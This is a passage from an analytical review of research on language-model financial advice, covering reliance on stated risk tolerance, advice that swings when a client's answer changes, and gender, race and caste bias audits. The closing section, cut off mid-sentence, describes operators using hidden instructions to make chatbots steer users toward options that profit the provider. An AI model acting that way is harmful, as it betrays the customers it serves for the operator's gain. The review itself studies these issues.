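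This makes feature concentration harder to interpret. If few clients are near their ceilings, good advice follows the risk answer for almost everyone, and an adviser that never checks the ceiling scores nearly the same as one that always does. The difference should show up among Ross and Lo's clients, because about a quarter of them have a timeline of five years or less and some owe as much as $2 million. GPT-4o's score of 0.78 is therefore more worrying than it would be for a group of 35-year-olds with steady jobs and no debts. A more direct test would be to pick out the clients who gave aggressive risk answers but have short timelines and little money to spare, and see how much each model told them to put into stocks.

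### Models from other developers

Models other than OpenAI's also rely heavily on stated risk tolerance. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) found this in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, when they gave 64 investor profiles to 32 models. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues considered this reliance broadly appropriate, because portfolio theory also bases the mix of investments on the investor's attitude to risk. In *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected risk capacity as well as tolerance but were rather insensitive to the investment horizon. The horizon shouldn't matter under Merton's assumptions, but it matters a great deal for the builder with ten months to go.

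*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), from Bond University in Australia, reports more favourable results. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies many traits at once and estimates from the resulting choices how much each trait matters. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose among portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks for 1,000 invented investors, five times per investor. Each model gave the same answer all five times for at least 83% of the investors.

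Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the strongest effects in all three models, but the investor's goal, income and age also mattered. Raising the investor's income from $50,000 to $300,000 multiplied the odds of a riskier portfolio by 10 for GPT 5.5 and by about 3 for Claude.

These results contradict Ross and Lo's less than they may seem to. The Bond study tested whether each fact had a detectable effect, and 5,000 choices per model are enough to detect quite small effects. Feature concentration instead compares the sizes of the effects. The risk answer could also still override everything else. In parts of the data, mostly from GPT 5.5, investors with a conservative risk tolerance always got the 30% portfolio.

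Given the same facts, the three models agreed on only 73% of the investors. Claude chose the 30% portfolio for 28% of them, compared with 49% for GPT 5.5 and 47% for Gemini. GPT 5.5 and Gemini recommended less risk for education savings than for retirement savings, while Claude recommended more. Taking less risk with education savings seems better, since college fees are due on fixed dates and many people can postpone retirement a little.

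In one example, a single man of 45 earns $300,000, has moderate risk tolerance and is investing for retirement over 30 years. GPT 5.5 had an estimated 4% chance of giving him the 90% portfolio, compared with 17% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. If he were 62, the chance would be 12 percentage points lower with Claude but only about 2 points lower with Gemini.

*One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, using each country's own language. The advice was nearly uniform across countries, although the explanations cited local circumstances. It varied more with the model the household consulted. The models also did not account for the household's balance sheet (what it owns and owes), even when the prompt stated it.

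### How much the client's answer should count

A defender of the models could reply that the client's wishes should come first. The money belongs to the client, and an adviser would be overbearing if it put a frightened person into stocks because their age and income meant they could bear the risk. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), who tested seven newer models from five developers in *Same Person, Different Advice*, agree that clients should be the ones to say how much risk they are willing to take.

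Human advisers follow the client's answer less closely than language models do. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues found in an online experiment (*Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*) that professional and lay advisers responded to investors' traits broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but that their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their advice. Bakshi and colleagues cite a later study by the same researchers, in which a language model was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as the human advisers were. Some of that difference may be an advantage of the model, if it means that clients get portfolios that reflect their own preferences rather than the adviser's.

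But respecting the client's wishes doesn't justify ignoring the rest of his profile. The builder wants to take risks, but he presumably wants to pay his tax bill too. Advice to put 80% of his savings into stocks serves the first wish and undermines the second. Ross and Lo add that people overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses, and that a single questionnaire answer would be an unreliable measure even without these swings.

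The argument for following the client's wishes is stronger when the client is cautious, since nobody has to take a risk just because they can afford it. But following the answer mechanically can still be expensive. Bakshi and colleagues described 100 real American households to each model eleven times, changing only the answer, from 0 to 10, to a question about willingness to take risk. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100, whatever their age or wealth.

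If the 30-year-old with $50,000 saved and future earnings worth $800,000 has a γ of 8, life-cycle theory would still put all the savings into stocks, because $50,000 is only 6% of the person's total wealth. With the equity premium and volatility assumed in the previous section, the stocks would earn an average of $2,000 a year more than the safe asset, and the deduction for risk would be only about $380. An adviser shouldn't insist on stocks, because a client who would panic and sell in a crash may be right to refuse them, but it should at least tell the client what refusing is likely to cost.

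### Invented clients and real ones

Ross and Lo's method produces some implausible clients, such as a 75-year-old with a timeline of more than 30 years, or a 25-year-old with $8 million in savings and an income of $15,000. A model might fall back on the risk answer when the rest of a profile makes little sense. The weights also depend on the mix of clients. If all of them were between 40 and 45, age would explain almost nothing, even for an adviser whose advice changed steeply with age. Ross and Lo acknowledge that the test should be repeated on realistic profiles, and suggest using the Survey of Consumer Finances, the US Federal Reserve's survey of household wealth.

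Bakshi and colleagues took their households from that survey, and the risk answer still dominated. Depending on the model, the recommended equity share was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at an answer of 10 than at 0. Real investors' equity shares vary much less with the answer. Based on their holdings, the share for these households would be between 26% and 37% across the whole scale. The contrast makes it unlikely that the risk answer dominates because the clients are invented, although real investors are slow to change their portfolios and aren't a standard of good advice.

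Letting risk tolerance vary independently of other traits is also fairly realistic. Among 2,859 households in an earlier round of the survey, age, education, income and wealth together explained only 21% of the variation in answers to a similar question.

The newer models did take other facts into account. At an answer of 10, they recommended about 85% in stocks to clients under 40 and 55% to those aged 60 and over, so age limited the stock share for bold clients. For the most cautious clients, age made no difference to the recommendations of two of the models. Feature concentration would miss this pattern because it gives each fact one weight for the whole population.

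All these studies gave the models a tidy profile with the risk answer clearly labelled. People who type a question into ChatGPT may never mention their risk tolerance, so the model must rely on whatever else they say. When Choukhmane and colleagues used messages in people's own words, age clearly affected the advice. A bank whose chatbot starts with a risk questionnaire is probably more exposed to this fault. It can test for the fault by keeping the risk answer fixed while changing the client's savings, debts and the date they need the money.

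## Different advice when the same person answers twice

Ross and Lo found that GPT models rely mainly on a client's stated risk tolerance. When an adviser relies this heavily on one answer, any error in that answer carries over into the advice. Someone who picks "average risk" on a bad day and a bolder option on a good one will get two different portfolios, but would have to ask twice to find out. In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues measured this effect by giving seven models the answers that real people had given to the same question at two different times.

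### How often people change their answer

The Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed its 2007 households again in 2009. Both times it asked how much financial risk the person was willing to take, with four possible answers ranging from none to "substantial". Of the 3,712 people who answered both times, 41% chose a different answer the second time, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.47.

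The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people had good reason to change their minds. But the average answer barely moved, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4, which means the changes mostly cancelled out. No crisis fell between the two rounds of a smaller study in Basel and Berlin, whose 171 participants rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, about six months apart. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of participants changed their rating by at least two points.

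### The same household, advised twice

For the main audit, Bakshi and colleagues drew 800 households with at least $5,000 in financial assets from the American survey. Each prompt gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, followed by the risk question and one of the household's two answers. The model replied only with the percentage to hold in stocks. Each model advised every household twice, once with the household's 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer. All the other facts stayed at their 2007 values, so only the risk answer could change the advice.

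To check how much the models' answers vary on their own, the researchers also sent the same prompt twice for each of the first 200 households. The table shows the average change in the recommended equity share, in percentage points.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
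| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The numbers in the first column are lower than those in the second because more than half of the households gave the same answer both times. Depending on the model, the advice changed by 20 points or more for between 23% and 35% of all households.

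The swing persisted in several checks. Three rewritten prompts, including one that told the model to act in the client's best interest, changed it by at most 2.5 points. Lowering the models' randomness setting made no detectable difference. With the six-month ratings from Basel and Berlin, the swing was 11 to 18 points, so the 2008 crisis doesn't explain it.

An auditor who only repeated prompts would have rated these models as very steady. Users can't average this noise away by asking the chatbot again, because the error is in their own answer and stays the same each time. The usual test with invented clients would also miss the problem. It checks whether bolder clients get more stocks, so models score well for the sensitivity that causes the swing.

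Bakshi and colleagues measured recommendations, not losses. The Merton formula, with the 18% stock volatility assumed earlier, gives a rough idea of the possible loss for a client with a γ of 3 whose goals haven't changed. If two recommendations are 32 points apart and one is exactly right, the other costs the client the equivalent of 0.5% a year. If the right stock share is halfway between them, each costs about 0.12% a year.

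### Would a human adviser do the same?

Any adviser that bases the portfolio largely on one answer would also change its recommendation when that answer changes, even a paper questionnaire with a table matching answers to portfolios. Human advisers' recommendations probably change less, because they depend less on the answer.

In 2015, Rumpf and colleagues surveyed 424 independent professional advisers and 450 lay people in Germany who had passed a short test of financial knowledge. Each saw five invented clients, described by up to 14 characteristics, and recommended how much of the client's retirement money to put into risky assets. For each step up in the client's declared risk tolerance, the professionals raised the risky share by about 5.3 points on average and the lay people by 3.8, which adds up to roughly 21 and 15 points between a low tolerance (1) and a high one (5). In Bakshi and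 colleagues' audit, the models' recommendations changed by 48 to 72 points between the ends of a 0–10 scale. The comparison is loose because the scales and clients differ, but it fits the threefold gap that Rumpf's team later found between a language model and people. According to Choukhmane and colleagues, that later study also found a good deal of random variation in language models' advice.

The professionals recommended about 29 points less in risky assets to clients over 65 than to those under 35, while the lay people's recommendations differed by only 12. A different answer about risk would therefore have changed the professionals' advice less than replacing a young client with an old one.

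But human advice varies with the person who gives it. Advisers who held more risky assets themselves recommended more of them to others, and this was as true of professionals as of lay people. Rumpf and colleagues also cite a study of Canadian clients in which the adviser's identity explained one and a half times as much of the variation in portfolios as all the client characteristics combined. Changing advisers may therefore alter the advice a client receives at least as much as changing an answer would.

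### How much the advice should move

Some movement is right. If a client's attitude to risk matters and the answer contains some information about it, a new answer should change the advice. To work out by how much, Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, which psychologists developed for interpreting imperfect tests. It treats the stated answer x as

x = t + e

where t is the client's real attitude and e is noise, such as a misread option or a passing mood. If the noise is new each time and unrelated to the attitude, then t is all that two answers from the same person have in common. The correlation between the answers, ρ, therefore equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from real attitudes. This share is called the answer's reliability. Here it is 0.47, and the other 0.53 is noise.

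The adviser also knows the client's age, education, income and wealth, which together predict a share R² = 0.21 of the variation in answers. Noise has nothing to do with those facts, so all of that 0.21 must be real attitude. Taking it out leaves 0.79 of the variation, of which 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 is real attitude and 0.53 is noise. When an answer differs from what the facts predict, the part of the difference that the adviser should believe is

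λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = 0.26 / 0.79 ≈ 0.33

and the best estimate of the client's attitude is

predicted answer + λ × (stated answer − predicted answer)

The client in the study's sample prompt is 46, earns $43,000 a year and has $37,000 in financial assets. With the four answers numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), these facts might predict an answer of 1.8. If the client chooses "average" risk, which is 2, the estimate is 1.8 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 1.87. If the client chooses "no risk" two years later, the estimate is 1.8 − 0.33 × 0.8 = 1.54. The estimate therefore falls by a third of a level when the answer falls by a whole level.

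GPT-6.1 Sol's advice changes by 26.7 points per level on average. At that rate, the client would take about $9,900 out of stocks after the second answer. If an adviser gave the answer only as much weight as its reliability justified, its advice would change by 8.8 points, and the client would take out about $3,300.

Without the discount, noise also biases the advice given to clients at the ends of the scale. People who say "no risk" include some who are truly that cautious and some whose answer happened to come out low, so their average attitude is a little bolder than the answer suggests. Advice based on the raw answer is therefore too cautious for this group on average, and too bold for the group at the other end. These errors can cancel out across all clients, so an auditor who looked only at the overall average could miss both.

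### The assumption behind the benchmark

This calculation requires knowing how strongly each model would respond to a client's real attitude, which nobody can observe. A model might already discount the answer, in which case applying λ would discount it twice. Bakshi and colleagues tried to work around this by adding a line to the prompt saying that answers to the question were very reliable and that almost everyone gives the same answer when asked again. They assume that a model given this line responds to the answer as it would to the client's real attitude.

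Without the line, the advice moved 96 to 100% as much as with it for five models, 89% as much for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% as much for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If a model had discounted the answer correctly, its advice would have moved only 33% as much. On this assumption, the swings were between 2.4 times (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 3.3 times (Mistral Large 4) as large as the answer's reliability justifies.

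The assumption could be wrong. The estimates overstate the excess if a model ignored the added line and kept discounting, and understate it if the line made a model give the answer more weight than it would give the real attitude.

The result also depends on ρ. Some of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were probably genuine, so 0.47 is probably too low. If ρ were 0.57, the figure from Basel and Berlin, the swings would be 1.8 to 2.4 times too large. If it were 0.8, which is higher than any retest of a single risk question that the researchers know of, λ would be 0.75. Six models' swings would still be 1.3 to 1.5 times too large, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's would be about right. So most of the models seem to overreact under any plausible reliability, but by how much is quite uncertain.

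Even a model that met this benchmark exactly could be giving bad advice. The benchmark is based on each model's own rule for turning attitude to risk into a stock allocation, and it tests only whether the model applies that rule consistently to a noisy answer.

### Younger clients

The swing averaged 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Among the younger group, 53% changed their answers, compared with 34% of the older group. The models also adjusted the equity share more for younger people, by 8.4 points for each point of change on the 0–10 scale compared with 5.2 for the older group, because the models cap older clients' equity shares.

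Life-cycle theory calls for the opposite for many of these younger clients. The 30-year-old with $50,000 saved, for example, should hold only stocks whether their γ is 3 or 8, so a one-level change in their answer should hardly change the advice unless it reveals that they would sell in a panic. The benchmark, which uses the models' own rules, is probably too lenient in such cases.

Poorer households also got less stable advice. The average swing was 17.1 points in the bottom third by net worth and 11.2 in the top third. Much of this gap reflects age, since the poorer households were younger. After adjusting for age, income and education, the effect of wealth was too small to distinguish from zero. The sample left out households with less than $5,000, so it can't show how stable the advice would be for the poorest.

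### Warning the model, or asking for more answers

The simplest remedy is to tell the model about the problem. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The note cut the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the models, but by only 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing fell from 11.2 to 5.2 points, close to its benchmark of 4.6.

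However, the note also changed the advice. Clients who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk were told to hold 22% in stocks on average, up from 4%. For clients who gave the two boldest answers, the recommended share fell by 6 to 8 points. The models moved everyone towards a generic middle portfolio, whereas correct discounting would move each client towards what their own facts predict. The models gave more weight to the facts, but mostly to age. In the Basel and Berlin profiles, which contained little besides the rating, the note mainly made different people's advice more alike.

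The second remedy was to ask more questions. The Basel and Berlin participants had also said how likely they were to invest in a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. Adding these three replies cut the swing by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six models. But it narrowed the differences in advice between clients by about as much, so the advice was no steadier relative to those differences. It also lowered the average equity share by 6 to 12 points.

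These questions were about particular products, and a set of questions that all measured the same attitude might work better. Averaging three answers, each as reliable as the original and with independent noise, would cut the noise from 0.53 to about 0.18. Reliability would then be 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.18) ≈ 0.73, and λ would rise from a third to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.18) ≈ 0.6. The adviser could safely give the averaged answer more weight. Bakshi and colleagues suggest this approach but haven't tested it.

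### Asking the client what changed

A good human adviser who noticed that a client's answer had changed would ask about it. To test whether the models would too, Bakshi and colleagues gave them 200 of the households, with the 2007 answer on file as the previous one. In one version, today's answer was one level away from the old one because the client had picked the wrong statement. In another, the client had changed their mind. In the third, the baseline, the client repeated the old answer.

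The adviser asked the client which statement described them best now and, if this differed from their previous answer, whether the change was deliberate or due to a misunderstanding or uncertainty. The client gave a scripted reply, and the model then gave its advice. The table shows how far the advice moved from the baseline, in percentage points averaged over the seven models.

| | Client picked the wrong statement | Client deliberately changed |
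|---|---|---|
| Model advises at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| With the note about unreliable answers | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After the clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The note roughly halved the response to both a mistake and a real change, because it gave the model no way to tell them apart. The question removed nearly all of the response to a mistake and slightly increased the response to a real change. It worked for every model, leaving a swing of at most 2.9 points. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the gain came from the information rather than the back-and-forth.

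The drawback was small. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to the client who confirmed the old answer, and the other models' recommendations changed by about a point or less.

These are best-case results, though. The researchers supplied the question, and a chatbot may not ask it unprompted. The scripted clients gave clear replies, and none chose "uncertainty", which may well be the honest reply for many people. Real clients might also stick to their old answer just because the adviser reminded them of it.

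The remedy also requires an earlier answer for comparison. A bank usually has one on file, but a first-time user of a general chatbot hasn't given one. For such users, Bakshi and colleagues suggest asking a follow-up question when an answer conflicts with the user's circumstances. Nobody has yet tested this use of follow-up questions.

### Correcting an answer or overriding it

Moving a cautious client from 4% to 22% in stocks corrects the advice if the client answered by mistake, but overrides the client if they meant the answer. An adviser can't tell which from a single answer.

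A better calculation wouldn't solve this. In the worked example, the client who says "no risk" has an estimated attitude of 1.54, about half a level bolder than their answer. At GPT-6.1 Sol's 26.7 points per level, the discount alone would add about 14 points to the equity share, or more than $5,000 of the client's $37,000. If the assumptions hold, this would bring the advice closer on average to what such clients want, but a client who meant "no risk" would have more than $5,000 in equities they had refused.

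The case for leaving the answer alone is that it is up to the client to say how much risk they are willing to take. An adviser can use age, income and savings to limit the portfolio's risk without disputing the client's answer, but using them to infer that the client didn't mean it is harder to justify. A cautious 35-year-old shouldn't get a riskier portfolio just because most 35-year-olds are bolder.

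But taking every answer literally also gives people portfolios they don't want. A client who misread the options gets the wrong advice as surely as one whose answer the adviser has adjusted, and probably has less chance of noticing. Discounting is easier to defend where clients can see it. Bakshi and colleagues recommend that a company that discounts answers should do so in its own software, where people can check the calculation, and should be able to explain it to the client. A bank could also show the client two portfolios, one that follows their answer and one that allows for error in it, and let them choose.

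## Advice that changes with gender, race or caste

Bakshi and colleagues changed only one answer in a client's profile and compared the advice. A paired-prompt audit instead changes only a label, such as "man" or "woman". An auditor writes two requests for advice that differ only in the label, sends each to the model many times and compares the average replies. Any remaining gap must come from the label, because nothing else differs.

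This test, the reverse of the missing-facts test, checks whether advice changes with a fact that should matter little or not at all.

The repeats are essential because a model's answers vary. GPT-5.2's retirement advice had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. With that much variation, an auditor needs about 100 answers per label for a gap of 1.8 points to be twice its standard error.

### One word, 33 models

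In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) gave 33 widely used models from five vendors prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds. The gap persisted across vendors, model generations and levels of model complexity, which is unusual for a bias in financial advice. Giving the models more information about the investor narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

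If stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, the gap lowers a woman's average return by

0.018 × 4% ≈ 0.07% a year

Over forty years, this compounds to a shortfall of roughly 3% on money invested at the start. Someone who saves the same amount every year and earns about 5% would end up about 2% behind, because the shortfall has less time to build on later contributions.

These figures measure average wealth. As in the retirement simulations, a lower equity share also brings less risk, so the gap does little harm to a woman whose share was otherwise right. Most of the harm is to women who already hold too little in stocks.

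The narrowing suggests that when a prompt gives little besides the client's gender, the model partly relies on that label in place of missing facts. Choukhmane and colleagues used fuller messages and found that the label alone lowered GPT-5.2's recommended equity share by only 0.54 points. They attributed about two-thirds of the gender gap in advised equity share to the questions people wrote.

The gender effect may even reverse when the model has a complete client profile. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* tested models on clients with a stated risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income, whose names signalled gender and ethnicity. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no detectable gender effect. But with Claude Opus 4.7, the odds of a riskier portfolio were 1.44 times as high for women as for otherwise identical men.

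The results for GPT 5.5 and Gemini don't contradict Foltyn and Olsson, because the stock shares of the three portfolios were 30 percentage points apart. A 1.8-point gap would have moved only about six clients in a hundred down one portfolio, which the test could easily have missed. Claude's result is harder to reconcile with a gap that persists across vendors, though names are a weaker signal than an explicit label.

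Gemini also gave non-White clients slightly more conservative portfolios. It had an estimated 37% chance of giving the 90% stock portfolio to the 45-year-old man earning $300,000 if he was White, and a 27% to 29% chance if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other two models showed no detectable effect of ethnicity, but the difference between them and Gemini wasn't statistically significant.

### What GPT-4o assumed about Indian clients

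*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) is the largest paired-prompt audit so far. It contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o for invented Indian clients who varied by gender, age, education, employment, residence, caste and district. The prompts did not state the clients' savings or income. GPT-4o had to estimate each client's wealth, monthly income and savings, give advice, and then estimate the same amounts after the advice. The table shows average estimates in thousands of rupees.

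| Clients | Estimate | Women | Men | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, no district or caste given | Wealth before advice | 128.3 | 209.3 | 63% higher |
| | Wealth after advice | 194.9 | 291.8 | 50% higher |
| Age 25, district given | Wealth before advice | 12.0 | 11.9 | 1% lower |
| | Wealth after advice | 45.7 | 48.1 | 5% higher |
| | Monthly income before advice | 9.3 | 10.0 | 8% higher |
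| | Monthly income after advice | 16.6 | 19.8 | 19% higher |

In the first group, men finished 96,900 rupees ahead of women, but 81,000 rupees of that gap existed before GPT-4o recommended anything. The averages also depend heavily on older clients. GPT-4o assumed slightly less wealth for men than for women at ages 18, 25 and 30, but 54% more at age 70.

This age pattern undermines one of the audit's main conclusions. Mahajan reports that naming the client's district cut the gender gap in total resources after advice (wealth plus savings plus monthly income) from 46.8% to 7.9%, and infers that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it isn't given a location. But every client whose district was named was 25 years old, and the gap was only 3.6% for 25-year-olds whose district wasn't named. The drop therefore seems to come from age, and the audit provides no good evidence that naming a district helps.

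An AI adviser may wrongly guess a woman's wealth, or it may give her worse advice even after she states her finances. She can correct a wrong guess by typing in her savings, and the problem may then disappear. An auditor could separate the two problems by stating the same savings and income in a woman's prompt and a man's.

The 25-year-olds come close to that test by accident, because GPT-4o assumed nearly equal wealth for men and women. It still projected a 19% higher income for men after the advice. Unemployed 25-year-old men and women both started with no income, and the projection for men was 28% higher. Either the recommendations differed, or GPT-4o projected lower incomes for women from the same recommendations. In the second case, the lower projection might be a realistic forecast of pay in India and wouldn't make the advice worse.

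The wording of the advice suggests that the recommendations did differ. For the same group, 43% of the answers to men mentioned riskier assets such as stocks, against 34% of those to women. Answers to women more often mentioned government schemes (49% against 37%) and family (9% against 2%). In one pair, the man was advised to start a small monthly investment in a mutual fund, while the woman was advised to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme.

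Individual pairs of answers are weaker evidence than these counts, because two answers to an identical prompt would also differ. The same problem affects another of Mahajan's measures, in which a language model compared the answers in each pair and reported bias in over 90% of pairs. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of a sample of its judgments. But without a comparison group of pairs that share a label, we can't tell how often the model would report bias where none exists.

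Even a correct assumption that women have less wealth wouldn't by itself justify advising them to invest more cautiously. Under life-cycle theory, people should hold a larger share of their savings in stocks when those savings are small compared with their future earnings.

For caste, Mahajan used India's four official categories, which are General and three for historically disadvantaged groups (Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes). After controls for clients' other traits, total resources after advice were about 73,000 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes than for General clients, about 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and about 113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes. More than three quarters of each gap was present in the assumed starting amounts. Those amounts may also explain part of the rest, since a larger sum earns more under the same advice. GPT-4o treated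 clients who gave no caste much like General clients, and the gender gap was about the same size whether or not clients stated a caste.

Government schemes came up in 34% of answers to clients in the General category, 71% of answers to those from Scheduled Castes and 74% of answers to those from Scheduled Tribes. That difference could be useful, because some Indian schemes are open only to Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. It would be harmful if the schemes replaced investment advice, but nearly all clients got some, including 97% of those from Scheduled Castes.

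The audit tested GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 and is now several generations old. Current models may not make the same guesses, but the audit would be easy to repeat on them.

### Seven chatbots and the same household

Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini tested consumer chatbots in a smaller American study, published in the Journal of Financial Planning in June 2026. In August 2025, they put three questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, then repeated them, changing only the race and gender of the head of the household.

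*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports how chatbots answered a question about emergency savings for a 30-year-old with a $100,000 income, an unemployed spouse, two children and no mortgage. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended more for women and African Americans, while Claude recommended $37,500 whoever was asking. The recommended amounts ranged from $19,500 to $37,500, so the choice of chatbot alone could make a difference of $18,000.

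The next question was how much a retired couple should withdraw each year, and reports of the results conflict. Peat writes that all seven chatbots recommended 4% to everyone. Quartz reports that two of them recommended 5% to some households and 4% to others. In both accounts, the answers varied less than they did for the other questions.

The last question in White's *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think* was how to invest $300,000 for a 30-year-old with a low risk tolerance. Gemini declined to answer, and the other six models put between 15% and 40% into stocks. DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds for an African American man's household and 30% for the households of a white man and a white woman. By contrast, Meta AI recommended its highest stock share for the African American man and its highest bond share for the white woman.

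These contradictory results don't suggest that the models share a bias against African American clients. A 45-point difference is far larger than GPT-5.2's ordinary variation, but DeepSeek's free version may have varied more, so even this result would need many repeats before anyone could call it a bias. The more cautious answer may also have been better, since the client had a low risk tolerance, which 75% in bonds suits better than 30%.

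### When a label should matter

Chatterjee suggested that the larger emergency funds may arise because a model infers that a minority man would take longer to find a new job and would therefore need more cash. The larger fund is good advice if that is true of the particular client. If it isn't, keeping an extra $10,000 in cash instead of stocks costs him about $400 a year on average, assuming stocks return 4 percentage points more than cash.

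Life expectancy is a stronger reason to take account of gender, because women live longer on average. The retiree with $1 million in safe assets can spend about $51,000 a year if she plans to live to 90, but only about $47,000 if she plans to live to 93. So an AI adviser that suggested slightly lower withdrawals to women could be right. It can also improve its estimate of a client's lifespan by asking about her health and her parents' ages.

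A label such as gender, race or caste is generally relevant only because it helps predict facts such as lifespan, job security or eligibility for a scheme. Once the client has stated those facts, the label should make little difference. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* applies this principle by treating gender and ethnicity as irrelevant to the portfolio for clients with the same financial profile.

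Risk aversion is a harder case. Bakshi and colleagues used a calculation to correct unreliable answers about risk. If women are more cautious on average, adding gender to that calculation would make its estimates slightly more accurate. But it would also give a woman a more cautious portfolio than a man who had given the same answer, and she would have no way of knowing.

A gap between groups can do harm even when each answer is defensible. An adviser could justify either 60% or 58.2% in stocks for almost any client. But suppose ten million women with $50,000 each follow advice that is 1.8 points lower because of their gender. Together they would hold $9 billion less in stocks and give up about $360 million a year in average returns. If their circumstances and wishes are the same as men's, they get only slightly less risk in exchange, which the men could have had too.

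### How human advisers treat women

Human advisers can show much larger gaps. In *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar audit on advisers to four Italian pension funds. Each adviser read about a 25-year-old client whose gender the researchers assigned at random. The advisers were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend a portfolio focused on stocks when the client was a woman, though they recommended similar contributions for men and women. The researchers estimate that women who followed this advice would retire with 13.4% less capital. That is several times the 2 to 3% estimated above for the language models, although the calculations assume different returns.

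The advisers worked for fixed fees, so commissions can't explain the gap. Their stated beliefs can't explain it either, because the advisers said they saw no meaningful difference between the male and female clients in risk attitudes or financial knowledge.

Advice to women differs in more than its caution. For *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (2024), Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues sent trained men and women posing as clients to all 65 local advisory firms in Hong Kong. They counted advice as poor if it recommended only individual risky securities or only local securities. Such advice adds risk without raising the average return, so they could judge it poor without knowing how much risk a client wanted.

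At financial planning firms, women were more likely than men to get this poor advice, especially if they seemed confident or willing to take risks. Securities firms gave poor advice more often but treated men and women alike. Bhattacharya and colleagues think planners probably expected women to know less about finance and so be less likely to notice bad advice. Treating a person as the average member of a group in this way is called statistical discrimination. They consider this more likely than a dislike of advising confident women, which should have produced the gap at both kinds of firm.

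*Gender differences in financial advice* examined records of about 27,000 real meetings and found that advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women than to men, after allowing for risk. Women were also less likely to get a rebate on the upfront fee for the same fund. A client who gets no rebate is worse off whatever the market does, so this advice fails the dominance test.

Not every study finds a gap. Curi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which human advisers gave invented male and female clients recommendations with no economically meaningful difference.

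The Italian advisers improved quickly once they knew about the problem. Curi and colleagues told half of them that an earlier pilot had found a gender bias, then asked for advice on another client. The gender gap in advice disappeared in that half and stayed the same in the other. In the five months after the researchers told everyone, the gap in real clients' choices shrank by about 60%, with no similar drop in earlier years.

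A bank shouldn't expect the same sentence to work in a chatbot's instructions without testing it, since warnings about other biases have sometimes shifted everyone's advice or made the bias worse. It could instead delete the client's gender from the prompt, but other details can still reveal it. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, asked GPT-4 for financial advice and implied gender only through stereotypically male or female professions. Curi and colleagues describe the resulting advice to women as more cautious and sometimes patronising. Some of that caution may have been a response to the job itself, since professions differ in pay and security. A bank that also deleted the client's profession would lose information that good advice needs.

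## Chatbots that favour the provider's interest over the user's

A company can also bias a chatbot's advice on purpose, whereas nobody had asked the models in the audits of gender, race and caste to treat clients differently. The operator, the company that builds a model into its own product, writes standing instructions that customers don't see, and it can use them to promote whatever earns it the most. A bank that does this gives its AI adviser an economically harmful bias even if the underlying model has none.

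Harm is usually hard to prove because it depends on the client's goals. An experiment published in August 2026 avoids this problem by offering a choice in which one option is dominated, meaning it pays less whatever happens.

### Two funds that track the same index

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to pay a fixed amount into an index fund in each of six periods. Two providers offered funds that tracked the same invented index. Each charged a fixed fee on every purchase and took a percentage of the final value. If x is the amount paid in each period, β the purchase fee and α the percentage taken at the end, the saver finishes with

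(x − β) × (1 − α) × M

where M depends only on how the index moved. M is the same for both funds, so the market can't affect which one comes out ahead. If fund A has the lower purchase fee and fund B the lower final fee, A is better whenever

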